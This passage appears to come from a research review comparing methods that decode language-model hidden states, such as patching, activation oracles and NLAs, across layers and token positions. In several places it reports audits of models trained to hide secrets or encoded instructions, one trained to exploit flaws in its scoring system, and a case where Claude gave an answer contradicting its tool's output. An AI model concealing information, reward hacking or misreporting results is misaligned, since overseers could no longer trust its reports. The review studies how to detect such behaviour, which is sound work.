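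Feucht and colleagues also built a score that is high when information about the individual tokens in a sequence fades between layers 1 and 9, and used it to list each model's apparent vocabulary. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences it found in Wikipedia text were real words or names. In Llama-3-8b, 5% were, and many of the rest were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Llama-3-8b's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so it splits fewer ordinary words. In both models the score missed at least 98% of the words and names in the text. The loss of token information is clear on average, but it does not reliably identify individual words.

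*Inside the LLM Word Factory* looked for the step where the joining starts, again in Llama2-7B. The researchers split one-token words in two and compared the late state of each split word with that of the intact word. They then paired words that share their last piece. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Since both words end in the same piece, any difference at that position must arrive through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since the paper counts from 0) from the good run into the bad one closed 53% of the gap towards the good run's word. Doing the same with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap.

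When the pair shared the first piece instead, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues had described the MLP as looking the word up in a stored lexicon. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* disputes this because strengthening or weakening the MLP's output changed the result smoothly, without the jump the researchers would expect from a lookup.

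The model starts to build a word several layers before patching recovers most words and more than ten layers before the lens works best. The first layer at which a decoder finds a word can therefore be well after the layer where the model starts building it. Words with more pieces also need more layers. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

The twelve models in the paper divide the work between attention and the MLP in the same way. Joining a word's tokens takes 1 to 5 layers in models that encode word order by rotating vectors, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* adds evidence from the weights alone. The causal results cover only English words that the tokenizer can also represent as one token, so they don't include the rare words that most need joining.

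### Extracting facts from a name

Once a state identifies a person or country, researchers can use patching to prompt the model for facts about it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its largest city and New York City. They took the state at the subject's last token, here "States", from Wikipedia sentences that mention the subject. They then inserted it at the final token, x, of a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They tried every insertion layer and counted a success if the object appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one of them.

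The experiment covered 12 relations and 1,453 examples, all of which GPT-J could answer when given the question as text. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to pick the object from those in its training data. Averaged over source layers, patching was significantly more accurate on six relations and significantly less accurate on one:

| Relation | Linear probe (%) | Patching (%) |
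|---|---|---|
| Food to country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Company to chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Tool to task | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Fruit to outside color | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Country to currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Substance to phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Object to its broader category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The probe was a weak baseline. Six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can't predict an object that is missing from its training data. The probe scored zero on seven additional relations, including countries' capitals. Patching can use everything the decoding model, GPT-J, learned in pre-training, so its advantage over the probe partly reflects that knowledge.

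Patching consistently beat the probe in the early layers and matched or beat it in the middle ones. It did worse almost only in the late layers. The layers after the insertion can produce "New York" from a hidden state that only identifies the United States, so the early success doesn't show that GPT-J had already computed the largest city by then. The result fits the experiments on names and words, in which hidden states also came to identify their subject within the first few layers.

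### Why late states yield fewer facts

Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates of late-layer states to their shift towards predicting the next token. But a mismatch with the patched prompt could also make late states do badly, even if the next token played no part. If a late state is inserted at an early layer, it reaches components that normally receive quite different vectors. If it is inserted at a late layer, few layers remain to produce the answer, and the placeholder interferes with the output. The success rates fit both explanations, since they were highest when the source and insertion layers were both early to middle, and fell when either was late.

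The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and used it without a patched prompt. Where the probe overtook patching, the late states must still have held the attribute in a form that a simple classifier could use. The losses on those relations therefore reflect the limits of patching as well as what the states contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept that the information may be less accessible rather than lost. They suggest that a better mapping function might recover it, but did not test one.

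Feucht and colleagues' probes support the next-token account more directly. On ordinary text, accuracy on the next token rose through the layers while accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell. Feucht and colleagues fitted the probes to each layer, so a mismatch with a prompt can't explain this result. But they tested only tokens, and a fact such as a country's currency could behave differently. For facts, the best support is still Hernandez and colleagues' finding that late layers did no worse when the fact was itself the next token.

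Both causes probably contribute. To separate them, a researcher could learn a mapping from each late layer into the target prompt. If poor fit is the main problem, accuracy should recover for most facts. If the states have shifted to representing the next token, the mapping should help much less, except where the fact comes next.

### SelfIE: late states at a fixed early layer

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) published a similar patching method at about the same time, but they inserted every state at layer 3 of the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, whatever layer it came from. They repeated the placeholder five times in the prompt, put the same state in each, and asked the model to summarize the "message". They expected a fixed insertion layer to work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which might keep representations similar enough across layers.

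To test it, they used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each of 3,400 test passages described a series of actions and the condition of various objects. They took the state at the last mention of one object and asked the model to choose between two possible conditions, such as whether a chest was open or closed. The model was right 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and accuracy was higher for later source layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

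The rise is the opposite of the pattern for facts in GPT-J. It shows that late states don't generally fail when patched into an early layer of another prompt, at least in this model. It also counts against the idea that late states hold only the next token. The type of question may explain the difference. A country's currency follows from the country's name, which the model assembles early, but whether a chest is open depends on the passage, and attention may need many layers to gather that information. Choosing between two options is also easier than producing a name, so a weaker signal in the state could be enough.

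Chen and colleagues also found that insertion layers below layer 20 generally worked better. Accuracy was lower with the 7B and 13B models, but much of the drop came from the decoder failing to follow instructions. The 7B model gave something other than one of the two options in 27.17% of cases, compared with 3.84% for the 70B model. When they removed these cases, the three sizes did about equally well.

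SelfIE includes a way to separate the state's contribution from the decoder's. A model that receives a state for Mount Everest may go on to write that it is a popular tourist attraction because that is a likely continuation. For each generated word, Chen and colleagues compare the word's probability with and without the inserted state. If the two probabilities are close, the word probably comes from the preceding text.

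Chen and colleagues apply the method to several individual prompts. For a physics question about syrup, early layers gave the word "glittery", later ones gave thickness, and then viscosity appeared. Such sequences look like the expected progression from words to meaning, but the researchers present them as examples and don't report how often they occur.

### The fact-extraction tasks on newer models

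In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) repeated six of the GPT-J relations on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. They also gave each model the source text and the question as ordinary text, with no patched hidden state, a comparison that the 2024 experiment lacked. Averaged over the six relations, patching was right 38% of the time with Llama and 27% with Ministral. The text-only version was right 64% and 68% of the time, and it did better on every relation in both models.

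The gap was widest for currencies, where patching scored 31% with Llama and the text-only version scored 82%. It was small for athletes' sports, at 73% for patching and 76% for text only. Patching also scored lower on currencies than it had with GPT-J, but Li and colleagues used a different set-up, averaging over source layers 1 to 15 only.

These results cast doubt on the 2024 interpretation more than on the measurements. Since a model that sees only the text can answer the questions, a correct answer from patching may show only that the state still identified the subject. The early-layer advantage in GPT-J would then be an advantage in recognizing names, as the experiments on word pieces would lead us to expect.

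Li and colleagues chose layers 1 to 15 partly because using all of Llama's layers had given worse results in early trials. This agrees with the late decline in GPT-J, but they don't report accuracy for each layer, so their result doesn't establish what causes the decline.

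## Trained decoders compared across layers

A patching decoder is at a disadvantage because it was never trained to interpret the hidden states it receives. Training reduces this disadvantage, so if a trained decoder still does worse on some layers than on others, the cause is more likely to lie in the states themselves. But the comparison then also depends on which layers the decoder was trained on.

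### One oracle for several layers

Activation oracles grew out of LatentQA, a training task that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Its conversations include a system prompt that tells the model how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. Because the instruction is known, questions about the model's hidden states have known answers, and a second copy of the model can be trained to produce those answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Pan's team got its best results with states from halfway through the model.

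Karvonen and colleagues used 64,000 of these examples and added 336,000 yes/no questions about short texts. In another 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or just after the ones whose states it received. They took a third of the states from each of three layers, at 25, 50 and 75% depth, and trained a single oracle on all three. Its prompt starts with the layer number. They also scaled every state to the size of the vector already at its placeholder, so that input size would not depend on the layer.

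The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 received states from only one middle layer, so it can't be used to compare layers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the source layer matters by giving the trained oracles states from other depths. On yes/no questions about a text's topic or language, for instance, the oracles did about equally well at 25, 50 and 75% depth. They also did well at 33 and 66%, which were not used in training, but much worse at 0 and 10%.

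Karvonen and colleagues suggest that early states hold less of the relevant information and differ from the states in the training data. The oracle can do well on layers it was not trained on, as the results at 33 and 66% show, but both of those layers lie between layers it was trained on, while 0 and 10% lie outside that range. The input also puts early layers at a disadvantage, because the oracle received only one state, from near the end of the text, and attention has had few layers in which to bring information from the rest of the text to that position.

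Depth mattered more when the oracles had to uncover hidden information. Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to hint at a word without saying it, to conceal what they had learned about the user's gender, or to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. On all three tasks, the oracles did worse with states from 75% depth than with states from 50%. This result agrees with the preference for middle layers in LatentQA. It also fits the idea that late states shift towards the next token, since these models had been trained to keep the hidden information out of their next tokens. The oracles had trained equally on both depths, so unequal training doesn't explain the difference.

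The insertion layer had a smaller and less consistent effect. Pan's team inserted states after the first layer of the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues found that in Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores by 1 to 11%. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they found no significant difference in training loss and didn't compare task scores.

### Whether the decoder needs the layer number

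Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a single decoder on 31 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on features rather than whole hidden states. Sparse autoencoders produce these features by breaking hidden states down into a large set of directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as city names. The decoder, itself a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, received a feature and a prompt naming the feature's layer, and learned to produce an existing description of that feature.

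The decoder also worked on whole hidden states, which it had not seen in training. Li, Guo and colleagues scored each description by using it to predict how active the described direction would be on each token of a text, then correlating the predictions with the real activity. The trained decoder scored 49.7 out of 100. SelfIE, an untrained method from 2024, scored 43.3, even counting only the best of its five attempts. Both scores are averages over layers, so they don't show which layers are easiest to describe.

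Giving the decoder the layer number made little difference to its descriptions. On 100 test prompts, Li, Guo and colleagues found that 77.3% of the first ten output tokens stayed the same when they removed the number, and 75.2% when they gave a false one. They suggest that features from different layers may lie in roughly similar spaces, so the decoder can read them all in the same way.

Results from a simple lookup method support this. The method copies the description of the most similar feature in the training data. In Llama, it did better when it searched all layers than when it searched only the layer the feature came from. The evidence from Gemma-2-9B is weaker, since the two versions scored about the same (32.4% and 33.1%).

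Another explanation is that the decoder can tell the layer from the vector. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this on a related task, in which a decoder predicts how a model's answer changes when states from another prompt replace some of its own. They averaged the states over blocks of eight or nine neighbouring layers and trained a decoder to name the source token and block from the averaged state and the prompt. It named both correctly 98.7% of the time. If a decoder can identify the depth of whole states this accurately, it could treat each layer differently without a label. We then couldn't infer from the label's lack of effect whether layers represent concepts in the same way.

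Leaving the layer label out of training did not reduce accuracy on that task either. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.6% to 49.7% for Llama. But leaving out the state itself reduced accuracy only to 59.9% for Qwen3-8B and 45.2% for Llama, so the decoders were answering mostly from the text of the prompt. This makes the task a poor test of how they handle layers.

### NLAs: a separate decoder for each layer

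An NLA's prompt doesn't mention a layer, since each NLA reads only one. The describer, which turns a state h into a text z, is a full copy of the inspected model. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the source layer. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a trained affine map converts its state at the last token of that prompt into a reconstruction ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every state to length 1 and train both models to reduce the average squared error:

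L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average state at that layer:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always returns the average state has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. Before training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of ordinary text. The describer first learns to produce each summary from the state at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to recover that state from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the describer for texts that allow a closer reconstruction, which raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

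Comparing the FVEs of NLAs trained on different layers is hard to interpret. Because every state has length 1, the denominator of the FVE equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², which depends on how much the states at a layer have in common. Suppose ‖h̄‖² is 0.2 at one layer and 0.8 at another, and both NLAs have an error of 0.06. The first has an FVE of 1 − 0.06/0.8, or 0.925, and the second has an FVE of 1 − 0.06/0.2, or 0.7, even though their reconstructions are equally close to the original states.

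FVE also gives every kind of variation the same weight. If states at an early layer differ mainly in which word they represent, an NLA could score well just by naming the word. The reconstructor ends at the source layer, so an NLA for a later layer has a larger one. FVE doesn't reliably show which model's NLA gives more useful descriptions, either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions revealed.

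For the initial summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to list the features of the text that matter most for predicting what comes next, and to end with a description of the last token. The summaries depend only on the text, so an NLA for any layer starts out by learning to mention the last token and the likely continuation. Later training can change what the NLA writes, but the style of the summaries persists. An NLA's mention of the coming word is therefore weak evidence that its layer represents that word more strongly than other layers do.

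The three main Claude NLAs read states two thirds of the way through the model. This depth is a sensible choice because it is well inside the workspace band found for Claude with the J-lens, but that doesn't show it is the best one. For one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used a layer just before the midpoint because earlier work had located a relevant feature there.

| Decoder | Source layers in training | Layer named in the prompt | Decoders needed |
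|---|---|---|---|
| Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues for open models | 25, 50 and 75% depth | yes | one for all three layers |
| Feature decoder of Li, Guo and colleagues | 31 of 32 layers | yes | one for all layers |
| Main Claude NLAs | two thirds depth | no | one per layer |

### The layer sweep on AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of layers for a trained decoder. Bauer and colleagues wanted to make oracles less vague and less likely to invent details. They suspected that the original choice of layers limited the oracles' performance, because they believed most features are found between 55 and 80% of a model's depth.

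To measure progress they built AObench, a set of 11 tasks:

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | give different answers for the same tokens taken from different contexts |
| Hallucination | describe the model's reasoning without inventing details |
| Vagueness | describe the reasoning in specific terms that could turn out to be false |
| Domain confusion | identify the subject matter |
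| Missing information | find a gap in a question that the model has overlooked |
| Number prediction | give the numbers in an equation |
| MMLU prediction | predict the multiple-choice answer the model would give if interrupted while reasoning |
| Backtracking | predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |
| Sycophancy | detect an answer that panders to the user |
| Taboo | name a secret word that the model avoids saying |
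| PersonaQA | identify the persona that the model has been given |

Bauer and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to solve by text inversion, though they don't claim to have ruled it out. The overall score corrects for chance, so an oracle that only guesses should score around zero.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Every training run in the sweep used 50 million tokens and the same learning rate, and the researchers repeated runs with three random seeds (7, 13 and 137). The oracle performed best at layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, scoring 0.025 higher than at layer 18, the midpoint. An oracle that received the states from layers 21 to 25 together did better still, gaining 0.05.

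Other changes to the training made a comparable or larger difference:

| Change | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New question dataset in place of LatentQA's | 0.066 (from 0.244 to 0.310) |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | 0.05 |
| Predicting tokens in Qwen's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.030 (from 0.244 to 0.274) |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| All changes together, with stronger insertion of the states | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

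Replacing the questions helped more than twice as much as moving to the best single layer. Bauer and colleagues thought that many LatentQA questions asked for details of a prompt that the states might not hold, and that training on them would teach an oracle to guess. For the new dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of Qwen's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its states. The oracle received only those states.

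The 0.244 therefore reflects weaknesses in the training questions as well as the choice of layers. An oracle that has learned to guess would do so whichever layer it read, and a researcher who tested only such an oracle could underestimate how much information the activations contain.

The gain from using five layers was largest on tasks that compare models, where the oracle has to identify what fine-tuning changed. The extra layers and the new questions together also accounted for most of the reduction in vagueness. Bauer and colleagues don't establish why extra layers help. Fine-tuning may change activations at different depths, so reading only one layer would miss some of the changes. But the oracle also receives five vectors for each token instead of one. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the extra vectors may mostly repeat the same information and make it harder for the oracle to ignore.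 Giving the oracle five copies of the state from layer 22 would help distinguish these explanations.

Using more layers also makes the oracle's input longer and its training slower. Bauer and colleagues write that a single layer at about 65% depth provides most of the gain, although by their own figures layer 22 provides at most half of it. They add that the best layer may differ between models and applications.

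The result for layer 22 is plausible but small. AObench is unfinished, and several of its tasks use a language model to grade the answers, a method Bauer and colleagues describe as noisy. They report that the ranking of their main recipes held across seeds and minor training changes. But three seeds give only a rough idea of how much the scores of neighbouring layers vary by chance.

### What a peak at 60 to 70% depth could mean

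The peak at layer 22 suggests that hidden states are richest about two thirds of the way through a model, but it comes from a comparison of layers in only one model. The choice of two thirds for the Claude NLAs did not come from a comparison of layers. The results for secret-keeping models neither support nor contradict a peak at this depth, because 62% is about as far from 50% as from 75%.

The peak may largely reflect the choice of tasks in AObench. Many of them concern the model's reasoning, such as which answer it is heading for or whether it is about to change course. A model has to process the text before it can represent such things, so decoding should work badly at early layers, and also at the last layers if they have shifted towards representing the next token. A different set of tasks could move the peak a long way. In the patching experiments on Llama2-7B, researchers recovered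 whole words best at layers 5 to 7 of 32. Early layers would probably do best on a benchmark that tested only recovery of the current word, and the last layers on one that tested prediction of the next token.

Even within AObench, averaging across tasks can hide such differences. The best layer could differ between number prediction, where the answer is in the text, and backtracking, where the answer depends on something the model has yet to do. The full recipe improved results on most tasks, but this doesn't mean that they all share the same best layer.

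Training can also create or exaggerate a peak. In the original recipe, each layer supplies a third of the training examples. An oracle trained on one layer gets three times as many examples from that layer for the same total, so it should decode that layer better, whatever the layer's depth. If the layer 18 oracle was trained on all three depths and the layer 22 oracle only on its own layer, part of the 0.025 gap between them would come from this difference in training.

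A fair comparison across layers would give every layer the same amount of training. One way is to train a separate decoder for each layer, with the same data and number of tokens, which shows how well a decoder can learn to read each layer. Another is to train one decoder on all layers equally. This is more useful for following a concept through the model, because the same decoder produces every answer, but a layer could score badly because the decoder reads it poorly after training on a mix of layers.

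In either case, the researcher should keep the insertion layer, the scaling of the states and the number of vectors fixed. The questions should cover the current word, the meaning of the passage and the next token, with a separate curve for each. Choosing the best layer on one set of questions and reporting its score on another would also help, because the highest of 36 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

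Accuracy on yes/no questions can be misleading when comparing layers, because oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the states contain. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" on different examples, it ranked a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. If the bias towards "No" varies with the source layer, accuracy could rise or fall across layers even when the states are equally informative.

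A sweep of this kind is practical for oracles. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100 GPU to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B, so three runs at each of the 36 layers would take about 1,080 GPU hours. A rough version could take much less GPU time, since Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their tests within the first tenth of training. NLAs need far more compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning for a single layer took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours.

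## Which token to read: one position, several or the whole sequence

Researchers who compare many layers often read only one token. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), for example, examines when Llama-3.3-70B starts to use its estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. The researchers read 20 of the model's 80 layers, but at each layer they took only the state at the last token before the model's reply. They describe this as the model's working state when it would begin to write. That is a good reason to read this token, but it doesn't show that other tokens hold less information.

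### Why information gathers at certain tokens

Because of causal attention, a token near the end of a text can draw on more of it than a token near the start. A full stop might still hold more information than the word after it, even though that word can draw on just as much text. One plausible explanation is that the model has to compute certain results at certain points. It can retrieve facts about a person only once the name is complete. After a full stop, the next words depend more on the whole previous sentence than on its last word. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model has to start a reply. Full stops, line breaks and markers also mean little by themselves, so their states may have more room for other content.

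The evidence is strongest for the last token of a name or split word, which Kaplan, Feucht and their colleagues compared directly with earlier tokens. For full stops, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that the state at a full stop holds summary information about the sentence beyond what other positions hold.

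There is much less evidence for reading line breaks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the line break in the rabbit couplet because earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represented possible rhymes there. The rabbit also appeared there in Claude Opus 4.6, but one couplet can't show that line breaks are generally informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens.

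Researchers who read the marker that opens the assistant's turn mostly choose it by convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this marker on a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, because earlier work had often found relevant content there. An automated auditor later applied the NLA across whole responses and found mentions of these flaws most often at the marker. This result compares positions, but only for one model and one kind of content.

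The best position is sometimes early in the text. To find out what fine-tuning has changed in a model, Karvonen and colleagues subtract the original model's states from those of the fine-tuned model and give the oracle the differences at the first 10 tokens. They chose these tokens because Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that the first few often show the effects of narrow fine-tuning most strongly.

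### One token against the whole sequence

Karvonen and colleagues compared giving the same oracles the states at every token of the prompt with giving them the state at one token, where they thought the relevant information was likely to be concentrated.

| Task | Token chosen for the single-token version | Better input |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: name a secret word | marker that opens the assistant's turn | single token |
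| User gender: state the gender that the model assumes | marker that opens the assistant's turn | full sequence |
| Secret side constraint: reveal an encoded instruction | last token of the tag that marks the instruction | full sequence |
| PersonaQA: give facts about an invented person | last token of the person's name | full sequence |

On Taboo, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA examples named the secret word 4.4% of the time from the full sequence and 21.6% of the time from the marker alone. On the user gender task, the full sequence beat the marker, and reading only the last 10 tokens, which include the marker, raised accuracy further, from 97.0% to 99.5%. The useful states in that prompt therefore seem to lie near the end, but not only at the marker.

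The Taboo and gender tasks together don't support a general rule about which tokens to leave out. The Taboo prompt only asks for the secret word, and its other tokens reveal nothing about that word, so their states may just add noise to the oracle's input. But the prompt in the gender task also only asks what gender the model has on file, and there the extra states helped.

The comparison also pits the full sequence against only one chosen token per task, which may not be the best one. On PersonaQA, the last token of the name is a natural choice because the model should have identified the person by then. The full sequence still did better, but another single token might have matched it. Testing each position would show whether one does, and would take little compute on prompts as short as "My name is" followed by a name.

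How an oracle is trained also affects which input suits it. Pan and colleagues trained the original LatentQA decoder only on full sequences, while Karvonen and colleagues trained on a mixture of single states and runs of neighbouring ones, a difference they say limits the comparison. They also found that an oracle generalized badly if its single training states always came from the same position, such as the token just before the end of the text. For the yes/no questions, they therefore varied the position between one and five tokens from the end.

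Karvonen and colleagues recommend reading the full sequence by default. In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so an auditor can't try many positions and keep whichever scores best.

### How many states an answer needs

Bauer and colleagues varied the number of positions on a harder question, in which the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning partway through a problem. The original oracle scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the state at the final token, and 2.10 when given the states at the last 50 tokens.

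As a baseline, Bauer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B the same question and gave it the full text. The oracle matched this baseline with about 20 tokens and exceeded it with 50. In a test that used only the final token, the oracle would have seemed worse than asking the model directly. They therefore use at least 20 tokens by default in AObench.

Even 2.10 is less than half of the maximum score. The comparison with the baseline isn't quite fair, because the oracle had extra training in answering questions about text and hidden states. But that doesn't affect the difference between 1.26 and 2.10, because both scores come from the same oracle.

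Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles invented fewer details as they received states from more positions, and that the decline was roughly linear. They think the relevant information is often spread over many states, which seems likely for a question about reasoning that developed over dozens of tokens.

### What one state reveals about the tokens around it

How much an extra position adds depends on how much a single state already reveals about its neighbours. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-J. They tried to use the state at one token to predict what the model would write after the next token.

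Pal and colleagues' best method inserts the state at the end of a "soft prompt", ten vectors that they trained separately for each layer and used in place of ordinary words. The model first predicts the next token from the inserted state. They then add the original continuation one token at a time and check whether the model predicts the following token correctly. The method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table that lists which token most often follows each token.

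Accuracy declined slowly with distance. When the continuation was a name of several tokens, the method recovered the token after next 44% of the time, and the two tokens after that 42% and 37% of the time. Pal and colleagues describe these results as similar to or slightly below those for other text. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy on ordinary text would probably be lower. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's confidence in its next token. For the token after next, it was 26% when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% when that confidence was above 90%.

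The best layer also depended on how far ahead the predicted token was. For the next token, accuracy was highest at the last layer, but for later tokens it was highest in the middle, around layer 14 of 28. This fits the idea that middle states hold broader information, while late states specialize in the next token. But the method would produce part of this pattern anyway, because it inserts each state at the layer it came from. A state inserted after the last layer goes straight to the unembedding, so it automatically gives the right next token but can't affect any later one.

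Pal and colleagues also compared kinds of source token at layer 14:

| Source token | Accuracy on the token after next (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowercase token that starts with a space | 51.9 |
| Punctuation | 47.8 |
| Lowercase token without a space, usually the continuation of a word | 32.5 |

Punctuation tokens were therefore no better than other tokens for predicting upcoming text in GPT-J. This is consistent with the finding about full stops, because a hidden state can summarize the previous sentence without determining the next one.

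Their example "Marty McFly from" shows how position changes the readout. At "from", early layers yield places such as Australia, a film first appears around layer 6, and by layer 25 the readout is "Back to the Future". At the end of "Marty", before the model has processed the surname, many layers yield "McDonough".

Current work uses the same idea in both directions, mainly as a training task. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, an oracle receives up to 50 states and writes up to 50 tokens. The requested text never overlaps with the tokens whose states the oracle receives, so the oracle can't succeed by naming those tokens.

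Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the backward version alone, which they called PastLens. The model receives one state and learns to reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens before it, then learns to answer questions using the LatentQA data. The resulting oracles often did about as well as oracles that started from an NLA, and they took less compute to train. However, in one test, oracles trained on two or three million PastLens examples ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding text.

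Bauer and colleagues also point out that predicting the next words of a web page may require knowledge of the earlier text but little else about the model's internal state. An oracle can keep improving at such predictions without scoring higher on the questions researchers care about.

### More evidence, but also more of the text

A state usually contains a good deal of information about its own token, so an oracle given the states of the last 50 tokens may reconstruct most of those tokens and answer from the words, as any reader would. This text inversion is harder from one state. Karvonen and colleagues used single states for two thirds of their yes/no training examples because text inversion can solve many of these questions when the oracle receives the full sequence.

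A better score with the full sequence is harder to interpret in the secret side constraint task than in the gender task. The prompt in the secret side constraint task contains the hidden instruction in encoded form. An oracle with the full sequence could in principle reconstruct the encoded instruction and decipher it, without finding the deciphered instruction in the states. In the gender task, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the advantage of the full sequence is better evidence that several states hold relevant information.

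The activation sensitivity task in AObench partly addresses the problem by using activations from the same tokens in different contexts. An oracle that only names the tokens would give the same answer each time. Passing the test doesn't entirely rule out text inversion, because the activations can also reveal the earlier text that differs between the contexts.

The right number of positions depends on the claim. An auditor looking for leads can use the full sequence, because a correct answer is useful even if the oracle got it from the text. A researcher who wants to establish that the model had reached a conclusion by a certain token is better off reading one or a few states from that token and checking what the text alone would suggest.

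### Claims that recur across tokens

With an NLA, researchers can compare the separate descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether claims that recur in several descriptions are more reliable. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last 10 tokens of various texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the factual claims from the description of the final token and judged whether the text supported each one. For each claim, the researchers then counted how many of the nine earlier descriptions also contained it.

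Claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs. They acknowledge that Haiku 4.5 sometimes misjudges claims. They could check only claims about the input text, so the result may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

Descriptions of ten neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence, because the states come from nearly the same text and the NLA that describes them may repeat a mistake. In one example about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text never mentioned. An association that strong could easily recur at the next token. General claims were also true more often than specific ones, and the general topic of a passage changes little over ten tokens. Recurring claims may therefore be true more often partly because they are more general.

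Recurrence is also the wrong test for content that the model represents only briefly. In another case, Opus 4.6 gave a different result from the one its calculation tool had returned. The NLA's output mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. A rule that discarded claims found at only one token would have removed this one, whether or not it was true.

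### Averaging the states of a turn

Another approach is to combine the positions before decoding. Der and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders in preliminary work described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They did so because a sparse autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every token. Even a short transcript can therefore produce thousands of features to interpret, and many concern only syntax or particular words.

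Der and colleagues average the states at all tokens of one user or assistant turn T, and train the autoencoder on the result:

h̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ h(ℓ, t), summed over every token t in T

Averaging activations over a turn mostly cancels out content that varies from token to token and keeps content that persists. In a turn of 200 tokens, for example, a feature with a strength of 1 at every token has an average strength of 1, but a feature with a strength of 10 at a single full stop averages only 10/200, or 0.05. Averaging therefore suits a topic or tone that persists through the turn, but it may nearly erase information concentrated at one token. Der and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

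Der and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with conversations it had not seen in training. In one of them, the assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. Features computed for each token covered digits and numerical reasoning, but not the mistake. They chose this example by hand, but also compared the methods on 2,000 turns. To get a single list from the per-token features, they ranked the features by either their highest strength at any token or their total strength over the turn.

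In a matching test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the labels of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten. In a coverage test, it received two lists of features and chose the one that described a turn more completely.

| Features | Correct matches (%) | Coverage comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the turn | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Per token, ranked by highest strength | 95.0 | 67.0 |
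| Per token, ranked by total strength | 87.0 | 60.2 |

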